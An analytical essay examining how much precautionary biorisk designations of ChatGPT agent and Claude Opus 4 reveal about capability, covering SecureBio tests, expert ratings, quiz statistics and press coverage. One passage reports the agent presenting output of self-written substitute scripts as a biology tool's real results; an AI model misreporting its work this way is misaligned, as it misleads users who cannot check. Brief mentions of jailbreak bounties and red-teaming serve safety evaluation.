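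SecureBio used only some of the questions in its tests. It picked "hard" questions, which o3 answered correctly in no more than three of ten attempts, and "control" questions, which o3 always got right. On its virology test, ChatGPT agent answered the 10 control questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones, just as o3 did. SecureBio also chose ten questions each from two unpublished tests, one on dangerous human pathogens and one on general molecular biology, but the product changed during testing. It began to answer after about 15 seconds instead of searching and reasoning at length, and its scores fell below those of o3. Those two results are weak evidence of what the agent could do when it worked properly.

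ChatGPT agent improved most clearly on a question set SecureBio calls World-Class Biology, which tests knowledge few scientists have. It answered 4 of 10 questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Transformer cited this among the signs that the agent posed a greater risk than earlier models.

Ten questions is a small sample, but chance does not easily explain the gap. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would have got four or more right only about 5% of the time. The choice of questions is a bigger problem. OpenAI reports that SecureBio chose questions that depend on thorough literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. Choosing questions o3 got wrong tends to understate its ability, because some of those failures were bad luck. Choosing literature questions also favours a product built for research. The result is good evidence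 that the agent searches better than o3, but it does not show how the two compare on the whole question set.

SecureBio also gave the agent three practical tasks on a computer:

- **DNA fragment design.** The agent wrote code to design fragments for a common laboratory technique and got a perfect score in nearly every run.
- **Pathogen acquisition.** It partly succeeded, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
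- **Using a biological design tool.** It could not install the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

The last failure would matter a great deal to a novice. An expert might notice that the results were false, but a novice relying on the model for expertise probably would not.

Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models and could lead users to obscure publications. It could also handle several parts of a complex request in one conversation, including background, experimental design and practical advice. This resembles what Anthropic saw in Claude Opus 4, which improved mainly on long, multi-step work. OpenAI's evidence is thinner, consisting of two people's impressions and a handful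 of tasks.

### The experts' ratings

OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They tried potentially dangerous biological tasks and filled in a survey. On average, they rated the agent's success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. This rating reflects their opinions about the tasks they chose to attempt, not the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

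The experts thought the agent answered questions and explained protocols about as well as a specialist. It was weaker at tasks it had to carry out itself, partly because of incomplete responses and technical faults. The experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields most, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgement. It might do days of research for them in minutes.

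The experts' comments on less experienced people bear more directly on the threshold. They thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement. The agent also made mistakes that could set even semi-experienced people back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. But the experts thought the real threat would come from a resourceful novice willing to persist. Such mistakes would delay that person but not necessarily stop them.

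The ratings support the claim that the agent would substantially help people with some training. They are weaker evidence about novices, because no novice took part and the experts had to imagine how one would fare. OpenAI had identified help to experts with known threats as a separate concern and included it in its safeguard plans. Such help falls between its High and Critical thresholds.

To test for Critical capability, OpenAI had experts from Signature Science ask a version of the model without safeguards for help with new kinds of threat. The experts rated none of the conversations as Critical. The model could summarise published work well, but it gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing anything new that was both feasible and dangerous.

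### A quiz that tested the safeguards

OpenAI ran one experiment with novices. After a trial run with experienced red-teamers, it hired contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering subjects other than biology. They spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one about a toxin and one about a bacterial agent, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. Each person took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model, and the other with those resources plus ChatGPT agent.

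| | Without the agent | With the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxin quiz | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Bacterial quiz | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

The agent group scored 5.8 points higher on the toxin quiz and 0.9 points lower on the bacterial one. These scores cannot establish that the model could not help novices or that OpenAI had no reason to treat it as High, because the participants used a pre-release version of the product, while the seven experts and SecureBio had used helpful-only versions. OpenAI reports the quiz results in the part of the system card about safeguards.

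Safeguards can lower scores because the model may refuse a question or answer in general terms, a separate monitor may block the answer, or participants may lose time trying to get round refusals. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that, in an earlier experiment, students with the ordinary version of GPT-4 spent considerable time on its safety mechanisms. The quiz therefore cannot show whether a score close to that of the comparison group means that the underlying model has little relevant knowledge, or that it has a lot and the safeguards worked.

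The test also differs from the threshold in three other ways. OpenAI's definition of a novice includes anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background, but these contractors had not studied biology. The comparison group, like Anthropic's, had the web of 2025 instead of the web of the baseline year. OpenAI expects that a real attacker would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months. The quizzes lasted an hour, so they could not measure how much a persistent novice would gain, which was the experts' main concern.

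### What the p-values mean

OpenAI reported p-values of 0.95 for the toxin quiz and 0.99 for the bacterial quiz. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a particular assumption is true. Usually the assumption is that the treatment has no effect, so a high p-value means the data are compatible with no effect. OpenAI instead tested whether the effect was larger than a benchmark of d = 0.6.

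Cohen's d measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. At a d of 0.6, the average assisted person does better than about 73% of unassisted people, compared with about 60% at a d of 0.25. OpenAI calls 0.6 a large effect, though by the usual rule of thumb 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The published figures contain enough information to estimate d. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI states that its ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, so it is possible to convert them back into standard deviations. For the toxin quiz, these are

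4.3/1.96 × √38 = 13.5 points without the agent

7.9/1.96 × √48 = 27.9 points with the agent

The pooled standard deviation, weighted by group size, is 22.7 points. The averages differ by 5.8 points, so d = 5.8/22.7, or about 0.26. The same method gives d = −0.9/27.1, or about −0.03, for the bacterial quiz.

If the true effect on the toxin quiz were 0.6, estimates of it would have a standard error of √(1/38 + 1/48), or 0.22. The observed estimate of 0.26 is about 1.6 standard errors below 0.6. The probability of an estimate at least that high is 94%, which nearly matches OpenAI's published p-value.

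| | Toxin quiz | Bacterial quiz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated d | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| 95% interval for d | −0.17 to 0.68 | −0.48 to 0.41 |
| p-value recalculated from the intervals | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| p-value published by OpenAI | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The p-values therefore show that the quiz did not demonstrate an effect above 0.6, and they are also evidence against one. If the true effect were 0.6, a score as low as the toxin quiz result would occur about 5% of the time, and one as low as the bacterial quiz result about 1% of the time or less. The toxin result is only borderline evidence, since its interval just includes 0.6.

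Neither result rules out a smaller effect. On the toxin quiz, an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation fits the data almost perfectly. With groups this size, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a true effect of that size only about three times in ten. OpenAI would have needed around 200 people in each group to detect it four times in five. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot laboratory study of the earlier model o1, also had too few participants to produce statistically significant results.

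The two quizzes together give a slightly better estimate than either alone. The group sizes suggest that the people who took the toxin quiz unaided took the bacterial quiz with the agent, and vice versa. If so, averaging the two differences cancels out any gap in ability between the groups. The average gain is (5.8 − 0.9)/2, or about 2.5 points. Treating the two comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval from about −5 to +10 points. This is fairly strong evidence that the safeguarded product did not help much in an hour, though it doesn't rule out a gain of several points.

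Averages also don't show whether a few people gained a lot, and an attacker needs only one person to succeed. The standard deviation on the toxin quiz was twice as large with the agent as without it, so some participants may have benefited a lot while others did worse. But scores on the bacterial quiz varied widely even without the agent, with a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the difference in spread on the toxin quiz may have come from the people in each group. OpenAI did not publish how many participants reached a high score under each condition.

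OpenAI interpreted the quiz results too favourably. In explaining why it considered its safeguards sufficient, it wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", and used this as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous information from many small requests. The results support only the conclusion that novices gained no *large* uplift in an hour. The quiz did not test users who collect information in small pieces over several weeks.

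OpenAI had warned about this kind of error in 2024. It gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 experts and 50 students and compared their answers with those of the other half, who had only the internet. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and experts 0.88 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, but OpenAI still concluded that access might help experts find information about biological threats. It explained that many statistical methods aim to avoid false alarms, but that a missed risk may do far more harm when testing for danger. In a test designed with that in mind, the developer would have to show that the effect is below some acceptable limit. At a limit of 0.6, the bacterial quiz passes and the toxin quiz is borderline, but both fail at 0.25.

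### Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement

OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent was below the company's High threshold in cybersecurity and did no better than earlier models on tasks relevant to AI self-improvement. In more than 100 hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, it did about as well as o3 and the smaller o4-mini, though slightly better on university-level challenges and slightly worse on school-level and professional ones.

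OpenAI also tested the agent's ability to attack two simulated computer networks. None of the three models tested could complete either attack alone or with a rough plan, although the agent got further than before on the easier one when it had hints. All three could complete both attacks when OpenAI gave them part of the solution as code.

OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement covered software engineering, questions from its own job interviews and reproducing published AI research. On the research papers, ChatGPT agent scored about the same as o3. Browsing had helped with biology but made no difference on the papers, even though code from some of them was available online.

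The system card treats all of these scores as lower bounds on the model's capability, in line with OpenAI's framework. In SecureBio's tests, for example, a change to the product was enough to push scores below those of o3. Other scores may be too high, because a model with web access can sometimes look up an answer it is meant to work out. OpenAI calls this contamination and tries to remove it.

If the scores are lower bounds, the cybersecurity results do not prove that the model was below High either. OpenAI still took no precautionary step in cybersecurity, apparently because it judged the model to be further from the threshold there than in biology. The model needed part of the solution to complete even the simpler attack. In biology, it answered troubleshooting questions better than most experts, and OpenAI already considered its predecessors close to the High threshold.

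## How much does "cannot rule out" tell us about a model's capability?

A precautionary designation is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because a cautious developer will often be unable to clear a harmless one. A "ruled out" verdict from the same developer is stronger evidence that a model is harmless, provided the tests behind it are sound. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on how often the developer would reach that verdict about a dangerous model and about a harmless one. Here, a dangerous model is one that actually meets the written threshold, so it would give a novice significant help towards a weapon, while a harmless model falls short of the threshold but may still help a little.

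### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after the designation = odds before it × (chance of a designation if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of one if it is harmless)

If the developer would designate dangerous and harmless models equally often, the ratio is 1 and the designation should not change anyone's mind.

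Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose 1,000 new models are near the threshold and 200 of them (20%) are dangerous. A precautionary developer designates 95% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones. A stricter developer, which waits for demonstrated uplift, designates only 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones.

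| | Precautionary rule | Demonstrated-uplift rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models designated | 190 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Harmless models designated | 480 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Chance that a designated model is dangerous | 190 of 670, or 28% | 120 of 160, or 75% |
| Chance that an undesignated model is dangerous | 10 of 330, or 3% | 80 of 840, or 10% |

A designation under the precautionary rule raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 28%, because the developer designates two-thirds of all models. A "ruled out" verdict lowers the probability from 20% to 3%. The designation multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.6, and the "ruled out" verdict divides them by 8.

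The precautionary rule protects people better, even though its designations are less informative. It leaves 10 dangerous models without stronger safeguards, compared with 80 under the other rule. But it also puts those safeguards on 480 harmless models, compared with 40.

On these numbers, Anthropic's decision about Claude Sonnet 4 is more informative than its decision about Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 under a policy that required it to show the model was safe enough. OpenAI's framework has no such requirement, so the release of o3 without a High designation was less reassuring, especially since OpenAI later described its previous models as "on the cusp" of the threshold.

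### Which numbers matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the precautionary example the same.

| Assumption changed | Chance of danger after a designation | Chance of danger after "ruled out" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28% | 3% |
| Developer designates 20% of harmless models, not 60% | 54% | 1.5% |
| Developer designates 90% of harmless models | 21% | 11% |
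| Developer designates 70% of dangerous models, not 95% | 23% | 16% |
| 5% of models are dangerous, not 20% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 50% of models are dangerous | 61% | 11% |

A designation's value as evidence depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless models that the developer designates. If that rate rose to 95%, the same as for dangerous models, the probability that a model is dangerous would stay at 20% whether or not the developer designated it. The starting probability also matters a great deal, so two people who agree about the tests can still disagree about whether a designated model is probably dangerous.

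How much a "ruled out" verdict tells us depends mostly on how many dangerous models the tests miss. If the developer misses 30% of them instead of 5%, the chance that a ruled-out model is dangerous rises from 3% to 16%. Developers can miss a dangerous model by testing it badly or by testing an early version. Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 in the planning trial.

Developers can also be too sure of a low score. OpenAI warns that its 95% confidence intervals may be too narrow on small question sets, because they capture the variation between a model's attempts at the same question but not all of the variation between questions. A score that seems safely below a risk threshold might therefore not be.

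The 60% false-alarm rate applies only to models near the threshold. A developer could easily rule out the capability in a small, weak model, so a designation shows that a model is not far below the threshold. But anyone who knew that Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's strongest model would already have expected that.

### Weak tests make designations more likely

A rule-out evaluation can clear a harmless model only if harmless models fail it. Once they start passing, the test is saturated, and a pass no longer helps the developer distinguish them from dangerous ones.

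Suppose a developer has four sound rule-out evaluations and clears any model that fails at least one. A harmless model has a 50% chance of failing each one, independently of the others, so its chance of passing all four and getting a designation is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If three of the evaluations become too easy, only the fourth can clear the model, and its chance of a designation rises to 50% even though it is no more dangerous.

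Anthropic's software tests for Claude Opus 4 include an example of a test becoming too easy. The test, from the research organisation METR, asks a model to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic would have ruled out the ability to do software tasks of two to eight hours if the model had succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out.

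Anthropic also used a harder test of the same ability, a set of 42 software problems with a pass mark of 50%. Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 an average of 15.4, so neither passed. If Anthropic had used only the METR task, it would have had no low score for either model.

The same model can also score very differently when the test changes. Before testing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI updated its hacking challenges, removing trivial tasks and adding more recent ones. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, including o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI retested for comparison. Harder tests give a developer more room to show that a model is below a threshold, so a developer that keeps its old tests will have to say "cannot rule out" more often.

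### A small trial does the same

Equivalence testing is a statistical method for showing that an effect is small enough to ignore. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect, and a non-significant result in a small trial does not confirm that assumption.

An equivalence test reverses the usual assumption of no effect. Researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they would accept as harmless. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large and look for evidence that it is smaller. For dangerous capabilities, they only need to show that the model helps attackers by less than the margin, because a model that makes attackers worse at their task is not a safety concern.

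A trial of this kind has three possible results. If the whole confidence interval is below the margin, the developer can rule out a harmful effect. If the whole interval is above it, the developer has demonstrated one. If the interval includes the margin, the developer can do neither, which is the statistical version of "cannot rule out". This result becomes more common as trials get smaller.

Anthropic's planning trial shows how large this effect can be. The trial's margin was an uplift of 2.8×, but Anthropic did not publish a rule for how certain it had to be that a model's uplift was below this. Suppose the rule requires the whole 95% interval to be below 2.8×, the control group averages 25%, and scores have a standard deviation of 13 points. Suppose also that a harmless model has a true uplift of 2×, so its users average 50%.

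With nine people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the uplift is

√((13/√9 ÷ 25)² + (13/√9 ÷ 50)²) = 0.19

The trial can clear the model only if the measured uplift is below about 1.9×, so even a trial that measured the true value of 2× exactly would not clear it. The table compares this harmless model with one whose true uplift is 3.2×, which the example treats as dangerous.

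| | 9 people per group | 36 people per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless model not ruled out | 59% of trials | 7% of trials |
| Dangerous model not ruled out | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Chance of danger after "not ruled out", starting from 20% | 30% | 79% |

The small trial's false-alarm rate is close to the invented 60%. If the trial had four times as many people, the same verdict about the same model would be strong evidence of danger. To interpret a developer's statement that it "could not rule out" a capability, readers therefore need to know how hard it would have been to rule that capability out.

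### Epoch AI's analysis of eight developers

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined how well real tests could support either verdict. They covered the biological evaluations of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The analysis came out in June 2025, three weeks after Claude Opus 4 and before ChatGPT agent.

Ho and Berg found that benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were SecureBio's virology test, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They considered the virology test by far the most informative because it targets practical knowledge that people rarely write down. Many of the weapons proxy's questions seemed to them more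 like science quiz questions, perhaps because its creators wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models.

In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most public biology benchmarks, but by mid-2025 they clearly outscored the experts and were approaching full marks. Ho and Berg describe essentially all public benchmarks as saturated, except SecureBio's virology test. They conclude that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous" because benchmarks almost always leave out the complications of real work. The Bayesian example shows the same asymmetry. Ho and Berg still give some extra weight to models beating expert virologists on SecureBio's test, since it is difficult and close to the skill of concern.

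The science newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes a reply to people who dismiss these benchmarks for measuring the wrong thing. The reply ranks evidence in four tiers, the first of which is argument from first principles. An imperfect benchmark can still be worth running if the alternative is to argue without data.

Ho and Berg also complain that outsiders cannot tell what most of the other tests measure. Developers often withhold the questions, the marking rubrics and the reasons for their thresholds. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed rubric could help an attacker, but developers also leave out harmless details, such as whether the red-teamers were experts. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any individual test. Readers therefore largely have to trust the developers' conclusions. Developers may also have an incentive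 to test or report too little, since a dangerous result brings extra work and delay. Such under-reporting would make "ruled out" verdicts less reliable.

Companies are also hard to compare. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that Google DeepMind and Meta had been even less thorough. They knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. A model from one of those four companies might have no designation because nobody tested it, so the lack of one doesn't show that the risk has been ruled out.

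The third problem is that the tests largely leave out the physical work. Sceptics argue that making a biological weapon requires somatic tacit knowledge, bodily skill that people learn only through practice, and that written plans and multiple-choice questions cannot measure it. They also point out that a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to get without attracting attention.

Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but doubt that they are decisive. Expert virologists do not seem to regard physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge is not physical, so a written test can measure part of it. Many people also already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg suspect that requiring developers to test everything the sceptics ask for may be too demanding, because such tests are hard to run regularly.

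Overall, Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests showed only that the risk was plausible, largely because they could not provide much evidence for or against it. Ho and Berg still judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, though they noted that some readers might find its decision process rather opaque.

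These conclusions are consistent because a precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaving a dangerous model without ASL-3 protections would be 20 times as bad as applying them to a harmless one. Applying them would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was above 1 in 21, or about 5%. So Anthropic could be right to apply ASL-3 to a model that was probably harmless, and agreeing with its decision gives us no reason to think the model was probably dangerous.

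### The case that a designation is a real signal

Anthropic based its decision on several evaluations. Claude Opus 4 outperformed earlier models in the planning trial, the long virology tasks and the expert red-teaming. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, the speaker explains that SecureBio combines evaluations into a suite, with each one aiming to measure a specific capability. Gains on several different measures are harder to dismiss as a quirk of one test.

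How much several results together raise the probability that a model is dangerous depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose each of three results is twice as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one. If the results are independent, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a starting probability of 20% rises to 67%. If they all measure the same thing, the ratio is still 2, and the probability rises only to 33%. The three results for Claude Opus 4 probably fall between these cases. Deloitte was involved in all three tests, and a model that had only improved at long tasks in general would have done better on each of them.

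Experts who have spent days probing earlier models can notice when a later one offers a new kind of help, even if scores on a multiple-choice test have stopped rising. Outside testers reported a change of this kind in both models, and SecureBio added that ChatGPT agent was more accurate than earlier released models at identifying effective ways to cause harm. These reports are impressions, and testers who expect a stronger model may be more likely to see one, but the reports concern the kind of help that the thresholds describe.

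Anthropic's decision on Claude Sonnet 4 also suggests that its verdicts depended on test results. It ran nearly the same tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 and released them on the same day, but designated only Opus 4. If it had been designating every strong model regardless of results, it would have designated both. Anthropic also treated the question as one that further evidence could settle, since it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the protections when it activated them.

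### The case that it is close to none

A sceptic could reply that the tests were too weak to support any verdict about real attacks. Before either designation, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had argued that policy should rest on precise threat models and on experiments that have clear controls and resemble real conditions, and had warned against relying on assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigour. If the tests have little connection with what a novice could do in a laboratory, dangerous and harmless models will get similar scores, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1 however many tests agree.

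A comparison between the companies supports this view. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI released it without a High designation, even though the two companies' thresholds are very similar. Nobody outside the companies knows how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. It may have been less dangerous, since a model with similar general ability can be weaker in biology. But the companies' rules and tests may also explain part of the difference in verdicts.

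OpenAI's next designation is even weaker evidence of capability. The *GPT-5* system card explains the High designation of gpt-5-thinking by comparing it with ChatGPT agent, and repeats that the company had no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices. Once a developer has designated one model, it will probably designate stronger successors too, unless it finds new evidence of safety. Each later designation is therefore easy to predict, and is very little evidence of whether the new model can do anything dangerous that the previous one could not.

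A designation also gives less new information to someone who has read the system card, because the developer based its decision mainly on the results published there. Someone who raises their estimate of Claude Opus 4's capability because of its scores, and again because Anthropic designated it, counts the same evidence twice. The designation should change such a reader's estimate only as far as it reflects unpublished results. Anthropic withholds some biological scores and thresholds, so its decision still adds some information, but probably not much.

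The Claude Opus 4 designation seems to be modest evidence of capability, and the ChatGPT agent designation weaker evidence. Anthropic published thresholds for most of its tests and cleared another model under the same policy, so we can see what evidence would have changed its decision. OpenAI published no such thresholds. The most specific evidence about ChatGPT agent is that SecureBio found it better than o3 at research that draws on many sources, and that finding would be just as informative without the designation.

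### How the press reported it

Some press reports presented the precautionary classification as a finding about capability. In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices and enable them to create known threats. That is nearly the framework's definition of High capability, but OpenAI had only decided to treat the model as High, without definitive evidence that it met the definition.

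The article also includes cautious statements by Boaz Barak and Keren Gu of OpenAI that correct the headline, and Nolan's summary at the top says only that the model could "potentially" help. Someone who read only the headline would miss the uncertainty that the rest of the article makes clear.

OpenAI's staff made the misreading easier. Barak also said that "the risk is very real" and that an agent without safeguards could give advice closer to that of an expert. Both statements are compatible with the system card, because a risk can be real even if no one has shown that a novice would succeed, but they sound much more definite than the card does.

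The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is also stronger than its first sentence, which says the model "might" raise the risk. The article then says OpenAI chose the High category because the model could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI had used those words to say what it lacked definitive evidence for, but Semafor presented them as the reason for the decision.

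In the invented example, a reader who believed OpenAI had demonstrated uplift would raise the probability of danger from 20% to 75%, but the precautionary rule justifies raising it only to 28%. Specialist writers can make a similar mistake. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forum essay on forecasting capability thresholds, says in its section on uplift trials that frontier models "provide meaningful assistance to novices" but fall below the thresholds for significant risk. The trial it describes is Anthropic's, which measured how well people wrote plans.

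Coverage of Claude Opus 4 was often more careful. TIME distinguished a risk Anthropic had shown from one it had not ruled out, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* said that the model had not technically passed the threshold but that Anthropic could not rule it out.

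## What besides capability shaped the two decisions?

Before releasing its model, each developer had built stronger safeguards and expected to need them soon. Anthropic decided after its February 2025 launch to give its next top model ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI announced in June that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability. Each company also had its own rules for handling doubt, and each could gain or lose from a designation. These circumstances affect how often a developer would designate a harmless model, which largely determines what outsiders can learn from a designation.

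| 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Releases Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, then decides to protect its next top model more strongly | |
| April | | Publishes version 2 of its framework and releases o3, which it places below High |
| May | Revises its policy, then releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 | |
| June | | Announces that it expects upcoming models to reach High in biology |
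| July | | Treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry but not in cybersecurity |

### Anthropic's advance decision

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 but expected later models to approach or cross the CBRN-3 threshold soon. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic says it decided after that launch to give its "next, most advanced model" ASL-3 protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before its policy required them, and it expected an early start to help because they would need refining.

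Anthropic first tested the new classifiers on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It worked with HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who find security flaws, to invite outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably defeat a system's safeguards. This and other red-teaming turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it found fixes.

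Anthropic's advance decision makes the ASL-3 label weaker evidence that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. If Anthropic would have released its next top model under ASL-3 whatever the tests showed, a harmless model was as likely to get the label as a dangerous one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio was probably a little higher, because Anthropic had committed to ASL-3 only if it was still unclear whether the model was dangerous. Strong early evidence that Claude Opus 4 was harmless might have led it to drop the protections.

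Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out ASL-3 is better evidence than the label, because it describes the test results. But having safeguards ready may have affected that statement too. When a model's status is unclear, a company with safeguards ready can keep testing until it clears the model, or launch immediately with the safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, testing should ideally finish within about a month, but the company had found that models near a threshold take longer to assess. Its early tests suggested that the classifiers would add only "moderate" computing costs. A few more weeks of testing could easily cost more than that, so a company with safeguards ready will sometimes say "not ruled out" about a model that further tests would have cleared.

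An unprepared company faces the opposite pressure. If a model needs ASL-3 protections that aren't ready, Anthropic's policy calls for interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If the company can't take those either, it has to withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete its weights. It also can't train models of comparable or greater ability until it meets the security standard. These consequences would give executives a strong reason to conclude that a model was safely below the threshold. By preparing early, Anthropic made it much easier to admit doubt. This probably made its account of Claude Opus 4 more candid, even though it made the ASL-3 label less informative.

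### Was it a duty or a choice?

In May, Anthropic described applying ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as both required and allowed by its policy. Each description is partly right, because the company made two decisions. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it chose to prepare the protections for a model it had not yet assessed, though the policy did not require it to commit so early. By the release date, it could not rule out that the model needed the protections, so the policy required them.

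For such a model, the policy ruled out a launch under ASL-2. Anthropic could still have delayed the launch and kept testing.

Anthropic's remark that the policy lets it "err on the side of caution" would better fit a model it had cleared but decided to protect anyway. The policy's wording is a little loose, since a footnote says the company would "choose to implement" the safeguards for an uncleared model, but the commitment in the main text is firmer and seems the better guide.

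The duty still depends on the judgement of Anthropic's own executives, and the policy gives them no score or margin of error to apply. The uplift in the planning trial was within the limit Anthropic considered acceptable, so less cautious executives could have cleared Claude Opus 4 on the same results.

Anthropic also writes the policy. Freelance journalist Garrison Lovely criticised this on the day of the release in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). In 2023, the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely argued that it had not fully kept this promise, because the 2025 policy sets capability thresholds for ASL-4 but omits the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 version was outdated and that the board must approve any change, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit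 Trust.

A reader of Lovely's article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it was only *treating* Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. The answer is unclear. If a promise applies once a model reaches a certain level, outsiders will find it hard to hold the developer to it when the developer never says a model has reached that level.

Another commenter noted that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week earlier, and Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May. Its ASL-3 security standard does not cover insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Narrowing the standard shortly before the first launch under it made the designation easier to comply with. Lovely accepted, though, that Anthropic seemed to be keeping most of its commitments and had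 put substantial protections in place while unsure that it needed them.

### Why ChatGPT agent and not o3?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, in its first launch under version 2 of its framework. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High in any category. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family, as High in biology.

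Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' claims about safety, argued soon after ChatGPT agent launched in July that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3 either. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions related to their own specialities, and OpenAI had never explained why such a model would not give a novice meaningful help. He also found that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. If he is right on both points, OpenAI had no better grounds for clearing o3 than for clearing the agent, and the timing of the July designation reflects a change in OpenAI's judgement more than a change in what its models could do.

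OpenAI's statements from those months support this reading. In its April framework, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had "so far shown" even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. In June, it acknowledged in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rested on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. In July, it described its earlier models as already on the cusp of High. Over three months, OpenAI seems to have gone from treating inconclusive results as reassuring to treating them as a reason for caution.

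But the virology result shows only that this test could not rule out dangerous capability in o3, and SecureBio had found the agent better than o3 at research that draws on many sources. Stein-Perlman's argument therefore explains why treating the two models differently looks arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they were equally dangerous.

OpenAI published its reasons for the July decision with the model, before Stein-Perlman wrote. Those reasons address the same problem he did, but the argument from small gains does not explain why OpenAI made the designation for ChatGPT agent rather than for an earlier or later model.

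The labels also make the difference in protection look larger than it was. In the June post, OpenAI said that o3 was below High but already had initial versions of the same safeguards, which include training to withhold dangerous detail, monitors that block suspicious answers, and human review. OpenAI had used launches like o3's to improve the systems and "work out the kinks" in its review process. Like Anthropic, it had tried its safeguards on a model it considered safe without them.

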